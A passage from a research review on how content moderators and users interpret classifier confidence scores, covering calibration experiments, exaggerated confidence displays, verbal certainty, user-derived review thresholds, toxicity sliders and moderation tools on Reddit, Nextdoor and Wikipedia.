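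Showing people the model's confidence made them trust the model more when its confidence was above 80%, but made little difference at lower levels. Without the display, people trusted the model about equally at every level of confidence. The display therefore increased trust mainly in the predictions most likely to be correct, but it did not make final decisions significantly more accurate.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy attribute this to an overlap between the cases that were hard for the model and those that were hard for people. People usually agreed with the model already when its confidence was high, and they also found the cases hard when its confidence was low. They were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Overall, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%.

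A perfectly calibrated confidence display helps only if the person does better than the model on some of the cases it marks as doubtful. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its confident cases and 60% of its doubtful ones, with equal numbers of each. A person who always follows it is right 75% of the time. If the person follows it only when it is confident, overall accuracy falls to 72.5% if they are right on 55% of the doubtful cases, and rises to 80% if they are right on 70%.

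Moderators may often have an advantage over the classifier, because they can see the earlier conversation or know a community's slang. The simulations of human review described earlier assume such an advantage by treating the reviewer as always right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to create one by giving participants a piece of information hidden from the model, but the model was almost as accurate without it. With only nine people in each of their eight groups, they could also have missed a modest improvement in decisions.

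When a model is far better than people, almost anything that increases trust in it will improve the results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy cite Lai and Tan's earlier study of deception, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time. Showing people more information about the model raised their accuracy, but they also accepted its wrong predictions more often, so the display increased their reliance on the model without making it more appropriate.

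People may still rely too little on a model that is more accurate than they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the model had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer. An explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Each extra point of confidence in their own first answer cut the odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, so these estimates are rough.

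According to Loconte and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that combining people with AI tended to help on tasks where people were already better than the AI and to do harm where the AI was better. A site should therefore measure how its moderators perform without confidence scores before it decides how to display the scores.

### Overconfident and underconfident advice

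Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the displayed confidence is wrong. They asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs from three options. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again.

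| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | People who judged the confidence correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 28.6% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | Not comparable |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26.2% |

The last column compares only the miscalibrated groups because most people in every group thought the confidence was about right. An average calibration error of only ten percentage points in either direction lowered the gain by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. People followed more wrong advice when the scores were overconfident and rejected more correct advice when they were underconfident. Many of the safety classifiers in the benchmark tests have larger calibration errors, although this result came from city photographs and may not carry over exactly to them.

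In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, including the correct ones. Those with the overconfident AI followed bad advice less often but rejected good advice more often, and overall accuracy did not improve.

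A warning such as "these scores tend to be too high" may therefore be a poor substitute for correcting the scores. Readers know to trust the model less, but they can't easily tell how much less, or for which texts. A fitted correction such as Platt scaling adjusts the scores before anyone sees them.

### Whether calibrated numbers are the best ones to show

If people don't use probabilities as a statistician would, showing them a deliberately wrong one could lead to better decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea on four tasks. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, a person's income bracket, or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. The advice they saw was really the average answer of earlier participants, and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

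The researchers used data from earlier participants to model when people change their answers. They then chose a transformation of the displayed confidence that should make final answers as good as possible. If A is the log-odds of the original advice, the person sees:

displayed probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A) × (a|A| + b)))

The parameter a controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises, and b sets its minimum. With a = 1 and b = 0, the display shows the true confidence. With a = 1 and b = 1, it never shows less than 73%, and it shows a true 60% as 80% and a true 80% as 92%. The recommended answer stays the same.

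About 50 people did each task, and the researchers randomly gave each person either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggerating the confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When the experiment was repeated with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The combined improvement for American and British participants was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

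The gains were larger where the advice was much better than people's own answers. When a person and an adviser disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right. If the adviser is right in a share q of disagreements, each additional switch to the adviser's answer changes the expected number of right answers by 2q − 1. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people were right 64% of the time. If their errors were independent, q would be about 0.84, and each switch would add an average of 0.68 right answers. For sarcasm, the advice was right 78% of the time and people 73%, so under the same assumption q would be about 0.57 and each switch would add an average of 0.14.

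Sarcasm is the task closest to moderation, and exaggerating the displayed confidence offered the least benefit on it. People were also least willing to change their answers about sarcasm. In the data behind the behavioural model, they adjusted 35% of these answers after seeing advice, compared with 52% for paintings. A moderator who is right more often than the classifier when the two disagree would lose accuracy by deferring to it more often.

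This may partly explain why the result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who found that exaggeration lowered accuracy. Overstated confidence helps when people would otherwise neglect good advice, but does harm when it makes them accept bad advice. The two experiments also used different tasks and altered the confidence in different ways, which may also have contributed to the difference.

Vodrahalli and colleagues state that their method is not ready for practical use and can mislead people. Their experiment was short and gave no feedback on individual answers. Moderators who see the outcomes of appeals over several months might notice that flags marked 92% are right only 80% of the time, and start to ignore the number. An exaggerated display would also hide borderline cases, which are often the ones a moderator should examine most carefully.

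Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) raise a different objection to ordinary calibration in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They argue that a rational person will trust a prediction more when its stated confidence is higher, but that this leads to the best decisions only if the model's confidence also fits with what the person already believes. They call this property human-alignment.

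Suppose a moderator forms a first impression of each comment and then sees a harm score. The four kinds of comment in this invented example are equally common:

| Displayed harm score | Moderator's suspicion | True probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | High | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | Low | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | High | 0.6 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the comments scored 0.4 are harmful, as are 60% of those scored 0.6. But among comments the moderator finds suspicious, those scored 0.4 are more likely to be harmful than those scored 0.6. This could be because the moderator recognises coded threats that the classifier misses. If removal is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above 0.65, the moderator should remove the suspicious comments scored 0.4 and keep those scored 0.6. A moderator who sensibly treats a higher score as a stronger warning would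 not do this.

The solution is to apply multicalibration, which makes scores accurate within chosen groups, to groups defined by the moderator's suspicion. The display would show 0.1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 for the four kinds of comment. These scores are still calibrated and also reflect what the moderator has noticed. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez tested their theory on data from four decision tasks and found that people made better decisions on the tasks where the model's confidence was better aligned.

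That comparison could reflect other differences between the tasks, but a later experiment varied alignment directly. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people played a card game with AI help. Players tended to make better decisions when alignment was better, and multicalibrating the AI's confidence against the players' own confidence improved both alignment and decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that perfect alignment also lets a person learn the best way to use the AI from less experience.

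To apply the correction, a moderation service would have to record each moderator's first impression before revealing the score, which takes time. It would also need enough labelled comments at every combination of score and first impression. This may be practical for a small queue of difficult cases, but hardly for moderators who decide within seconds. A disputed comment may also lack the clear odds and definite outcome of a card game.

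These experiments are a reason to start from calibrated scores and then test whether an adjustment helps. Exaggerating the scores helps only when people are less accurate than the model, which can change when a site hires better moderators or its traffic shifts. Alignment keeps the scores calibrated, but collecting the data for it costs more.

### What people infer from words

Language models often express confidence in words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on how people interpret those words. The 301 participants read a model's answer to a quiz question, along with the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

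People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how often the models' answers to multiple-choice questions were right, and they were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC of their estimates was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

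Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers rose clearly from each phrase to the next. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at spotting errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the stated certainty. This agrees with the news study, where longer explanations changed more people's minds.

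To estimate the effect of phrases that reflect the model's internal confidence, the researchers selected the cases in which the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But accuracy did not improve on the multiple-choice questions, where people also gave their own answers. As in the income experiment, people knew better when to doubt the model, but most lacked the knowledge to correct it. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

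The three phrases worked partly because each participant saw all of them and could compare them. A word that appears alone is harder to interpret. The best-known evidence comes from climate reports, in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives words such as "very likely" official numerical meanings. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found that readers gave the same phrase considerably different probabilities. On average, they also read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings and to one another.

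Moderation labels such as "high" are even more ambiguous than "very likely" because they may refer to severity or probability. A label like "likely violation (70–90%)" would make clear that it refers to probability and specify the range. This format would be reasonable to try first, although the evidence for it comes from climate reports.

### Percentages, bars and frequencies

The experiments used several kinds of display, but few isolated the effect of the display itself:

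| Display | Study | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Position on a slider | Loconte and colleagues | None without confidence |
| Percentage | Li and colleagues | Other levels of stated confidence |
| Bars with percentages | Desmond and colleagues | No AI help at all |
| Correct "N times out of 10" | Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | The same model without confidence |
| Words | Steyvers and colleagues | Other words, and ordinary explanations |

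None of these experiments showed the same judgments as a percentage to one group and as a bar or frequency to another, so the better results with one format could come from differences in the task or the model. For example, Desmond and colleagues' bars came with a shortened and reordered list of categories, which may explain most of the improvement in speed and accuracy.

Colours have even less support, since none of these experiments tested them. A red, amber and green display would hide small differences in confidence and make two cut-offs very prominent. That could be useful if the colours matched the available actions, such as remove, review and allow. If the cut-offs came from an uncalibrated score, the display would make them look more reliable than they were.

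Zhang, Liao and Bellamy chose frequencies because earlier research suggested that people understand them better than probabilities. Their results show that frequencies can guide people's trust, but not that they do so better than percentages. Frequencies also suit moderation because the designer has to state what is being counted. Writing "Moderators upheld 8 in 10 flags like this one" beside a comment removes the ambiguity of a bare "80%", which can be read in several ways.

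A site can calculate such a figure from its moderators' past reviews of flags with similar scores. The reviews should be a random sample, done by moderators who had not seen the score. If they had seen it, the figure would partly measure how often moderators agree with the displayed score.

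## Surveys and interviews with users and moderators

Surveys and interviews can show what people want from a classifier and where they misunderstand its settings. They can't test whether a displayed score improves decisions, as experiments can. People also sometimes use a filter differently from how they say they would.

### How users rate a machine's decisions

A removal threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which operators usually estimate from their own point of view. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, asked users instead. They recruited 160 people, 24 of them for a pilot, and showed them tweets with the decisions of an invented platform, SocialNet. SocialNet ranked a post lower in people's feeds if it was confident the post was hateful, and left the post alone if it was confident the post was harmless. Otherwise, the post stayed visible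 until a moderator checked it, within 24 hours.

Participants stated whether they agreed with each decision and how strongly. In the main survey, half answered on a scale from 1 to 100. The other half used magnitude estimation, a method from research on how loud sounds seem. Respondents can choose any positive number and should give one twice as large when their feeling is twice as strong. Someone who has already answered 100 can still give 200 to a decision they like much more.

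Lammerts and colleagues counted disagreement as negative, divided each person's answers by that person's largest one, and multiplied by 100. This puts everyone on a scale from −100 to 100 and preserves the ratios between answers, which are what a threshold depends on. The averages from magnitude estimation were:

| SocialNet's decision | Value to users | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a harmless post alone | 36.32 | 0.10 |
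| Ranks a hateful post lower | 18.15 | 0.07 |
| Hands the post to a moderator | −4.82 | −0.31 |
| Ranks a harmless post lower (false alarm) | −16.69 | 0.39 |
| Leaves a hateful post alone (miss) | −28.08 | 0.92 |

In the last column, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People agreed strongly about misses, but they agreed about handing posts over less than they would by chance.

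In Lammerts and colleagues' data, misses upset people more than false alarms did, on both scales. In their discussion they write the opposite, that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished. The false alarms were also mild, since the post only moved down the feed. The pilot had described the post being removed, but the researchers dropped this as potentially controversial. Users might rate a wrongful removal much lower than −16.69.

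### From ratings to a hand-over level

Suppose a classifier has confidence c in its label. Accepting the label is worth c × V_right + (1 − c) × V_wrong on average, where V_right and V_wrong are the values of a correct and an incorrect decision. The classifier should hand over when this is less than V_handover, the value of handing over, which happens when:

c < (V_handover − V_wrong) / (V_right − V_wrong)

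For the label "hateful", the level is (−4.82 + 16.69) / (18.15 + 16.69), or 0.34. For "not hateful", it is 0.36. Confidence in the chosen label is never below 50%, so the classifier would never hand anything over. When Lammerts and colleagues tested three classifiers on two sets of tweets, accepting every label gave the highest total value in five of the six combinations.

They then repeated the calculation with correct decisions worth zero, reasoning that users expect them. The levels rose to 0.71 for "hateful" and 0.83 for "not hateful".

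The first calculation counts a benefit when the machine is right but none when a moderator reaches the same answer a day later. This resembles the mistake Elkan warns about, measuring costs from different baselines. If moderators are always right and their answers count for the same benefit, the levels are about 0.91 and 0.90. This adjustment may be too large, since participants could have already allowed for the moderator's eventual decision when they rated the handover.

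| Treatment of correct decisions | Level for "hateful" | Level for "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the machine only | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| No credit | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Equal credit for machine and moderator | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The business costs that Bachar and colleagues estimated give a level of 0.36, which matches the first row only by coincidence. Their calculation doesn't count the benefit of correct decisions, so the second row is the fair comparison. In that row, users' values lead to much more human review. The main reason is that a review cost the business 64% as much as an error, while users considered a handover only 29% as bad as a false alarm and 17% as bad as a miss, because they don't pay for moderators' time. Users' ratings also leave out the harm to moderators from reading hateful posts, as Lammerts and colleagues acknowledge.

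People agreed least on the handover rating, and it has a large effect on these levels. If it were twice as negative, the second row would fall to 0.42 and 0.66, and the classifier would never hand over a "hateful" label.

The levels also assume calibrated confidence. When correct decisions were given a value of zero, the best single cut-off was between 0.79 and 0.83 on tweets from the same source as the training data, and the classifiers handed over 20% to 32% of decisions. On tweets from another source, the best cut-off was between 0.96 and 0.999, and they handed over at least 98%. Users' values were the same in both tests, but the cut-off rose because the classifiers were often wrong with high confidence on tweets from the other source.

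### What people think a toxicity slider does

Some services let users choose how strictly to filter what they see. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people as they tried such controls on a simulated feed of 30 tweets. Two of the controls were five-level sliders. An "intensity" slider, with levels such as "very toxic", removed the most toxic tweets first. A "proportion" slider, with levels such as "a little moderation", removed five more randomly chosen toxic tweets at each step.

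The sliders therefore represented severity and quantity. Participants found both harder to understand than a word filter, and they found the term "toxicity" vague and subjective. One participant compared two insulting tweets and couldn't see why the slider treated one as worse. Another asked whether the rating depended on a word, an expression or the whole tweet. The researchers had used only tweets on which five raters nearly agreed, so a real feed would probably cause more confusion.

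None of the participants quoted in the study took a slider level to mean how certain the classifier was. Neither slider suggested that reading, so the interviews can't show how common it would be. But a slider that moves a cut-off on a harm score sets how certain the classifier must be before a comment is hidden. A user who chooses to hide only "very toxic" comments may therefore hide a plain insult and still see a coded threat that scores lower.

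More levels did not always give people more control. One participant wanted a continuous slider, while another saw so little difference between neighbouring levels that three seemed enough. Example comments helped people understand the levels but also showed them the kind of comment they wanted to avoid.

The direction of a scale may matter too. Intel's Bleep, a filter for voice chat in games, let players choose to hear "some", "most" or "all" of a category such as misogyny, and many people were outraged. A similar control on the streaming site Twitch sets how much to filter out, and drew no such reaction. Jhaver and colleagues suggest the wording could explain the difference, but did not test this.

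*Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) tested similar designs with 23 disabled social media users, in interviews and focus groups about ableist abuse. Most thought a percentage slider made little sense, because removing a random quarter or half of the abuse did not seem like moderation. They generally preferred an intensity slider, but several objected that "mildly ableist" trivialised the harm, and one compared it to asking whether someone had been "mildly" punched.

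Most participants preferred a separate on/off switch for each type of abuse. One participant found patronising comments more draining than open hate speech, because the writer of an open insult could be blocked. Another could joke about patronising comments but felt unsafe when strangers sexualised her disability. A single severity scale can't match both people's preferences, however well the classifier predicts average ratings.

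People seem to learn what a level does mainly by trying it. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), participants described what they wanted to avoid, then tested different levels and settled on one that suited their emotional needs. Several of Jhaver and colleagues' participants also switched back and forth between the settings and the feed. One wanted the slider to show how the feed would change.

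### What users say and what they do

*Take the Power Back* (2026) cites a national survey as evidence that US adults prefer personal moderation tools to moderation by the platform. For hate speech, Jhaver and colleagues report that 52.4% of 983 adults preferred a personal setting, apparently in the same survey. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so this result is consistent with an even split.

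Users also don't always use the controls they want. Many of Jhaver and colleagues' participants hesitated to filter strictly because they feared missing something, and one who had received rape threats wanted to see threats because they could warn of danger offline. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss*, most participants admitted they would find a button to reveal a hidden comment too tempting. One guessed she would click it about 80% of the time.

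*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, with 100,000 users each. In the first, Nextdoor hid some reported comments by default and offered a switch to show all comments. Members used the switch in fewer than 1% of the cases where it appeared.

The two results don't directly conflict, because many of the disabled participants were imagining comments about themselves, while most of the hidden comments on Nextdoor were probably about someone else. Leaving a default in place also doesn't prove that people like it, since they may not have noticed the switch.

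In the second trial, Nextdoor hid posts and comments that scored at least 0.70 on Perspective's toxicity scale. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but Grüning and Katsaros found no significant effect on 13 other measures, including visits, reading and posting. Some of Jhaver and colleagues' participants had quit Twitter because of harmful content, and a filter might keep such people on a site, but they may be too few to change an average. Offensive comments were also rare on Nextdoor, where users had seen about two reported comments for every 330 comment views before the first trial. Neither trial measured whether people enjoyed the site more.

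### People whose own posts are flagged

Writers whose posts are flagged mostly want to know why. In a user survey for *DeMod* (2024), a tool that checks posts before publication, only 4.6% of respondents thought moderation on the Chinese platform Weibo met their needs. Respondents complained that it acted only after they had posted, gave no explanation and was often wrong. They wanted a tool to mark the words and phrases that caused the problem. A confidence score such as "92% toxic" would not meet that request, because it doesn't show which words to change.

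Studies of behaviour suggest that notifying people about their posts can change what they write. Grüning and Katsaros describe earlier research on Facebook, which hid or removed comments based on a score for rule violations. Users whose comments Facebook removed were less likely to post similar ones later, while hiding comments had no significant effect. Only removal came with a notice to the user, so either the notice or the removal itself may explain the difference. They also cite a large trial on Twitter in which a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply reduced offensive tweets both at the time and later.

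### How moderators use flags and scores

*Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators about the queue where they review flagged posts and comments. About half of those who used the queue worked through it in order at least some of the time. Some started with the newest items because those discussions were still active, and others with the oldest because that seemed fairer.

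Moderators disagreed about how much priority to give automatic flags. Some checked automatically filtered posts first, to restore any wrongly held back. Others put reports from people first. One advised new moderators that "humans are always a priority over machines", but began with a list that mixed human reports and automatic flags. Most automatic flags on Reddit come from keyword rules and similar filters, so these answers show how moderators treat flags rather than probabilities.

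More than 84% of the moderators at least sometimes left the queue to look for context, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's history. *CST* (2026), which presents a tool for moderators, gives the example of the reply "I agree", which may support a bigoted remark or someone objecting to it. A score can direct a moderator to the discussion, but the moderator still has to read it.

In a smaller study that did put a model's score in the queue, Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025, *Mind Your Ps and Qs*) watched five Reddit moderators look for good posts to reward. The score predicted how popular each post would be. Two moderators sorted by the predictions and two filtered by them, but they then relied mostly on their own reading. Of the 13 posts they chose, four carried the label "undesirable" or "highly undesirable".

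This scepticism was reasonable, because the model was only moderately good at predicting popular posts and barely better than chance for comments. The labels were also misleading. Lambert and colleagues had replaced a numeric score with five labels after a pilot, and later acknowledged that "highly undesirable" sounds like a judgement of quality when it only means that a post is unlikely to be popular. One moderator suggested that the model's apparent mistakes could be useful, because posts with a high prediction but few votes might be good ones that people had overlooked. Moderators may treat a harm score differently, since ignoring a correct warning can hurt someone.

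Other moderators find their own thresholds by trial and error. In *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), moderators tested several toxicity cut-offs to find one that suited their community, and one wanted to know which phrases produced high scores. One of Lambert and colleagues' participants had turned Reddit's automatic filter down because it kept filling the queue with harmless posts. Adjusting a filter this way reduces the false alarms moderators see, but they may not notice the additional harmful posts it misses.

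All these moderators were volunteers who answer to their own communities. Paid moderators who have to follow a company's policy and meet its targets may have less freedom to ignore a score or change a threshold.

### Wikipedia's edit scores

Wikipedia's volunteers have worked with probability scores for years, but the software usually converts them into something simpler. *ORES* (2019) describes a service that predicts whether an edit is damaging, and explains how its developers set cut-offs for the filters on Wikipedia's list of recent changes. Patrollers, who check new edits, want to catch most of the damage while reading as few edits as possible. The developers first adjusted the cut-offs by hand with a design team, then automated the search for suitable values.

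One such search finds the cut-off that lets patrollers skip the most edits while the filter still catches at least 75% of damaging ones. If 400 of 10,000 edits are damaging, it picks the highest cut-off that catches at least 300 of them. Patrollers can then use the filter without interpreting a probability.

The list also highlights edits in yellow, orange or red when their scores cross set thresholds, so two edits with almost the same score can look quite different to a moderator. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* uses these abrupt changes in highlighting to study how flags affect what moderators do. Interviews are poorly suited to that question, since moderators may not know whether an edit's colour or its content led them to revert it.

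A newer tool, Automoderator, automatically reverts edits that score above a threshold. Early plans from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, let each community's administrators choose a "caution level" and, if they wanted, change the underlying number. The foundation also notes that many small Wikipedias have very few active administrators, who may lack the time or knowledge to set up the tool. Experienced editors who fight vandalism across many wikis would like to run it for them. They would still need to check the threshold on each wiki, since the base rate of vandalism and how well the model handles the language may differ.
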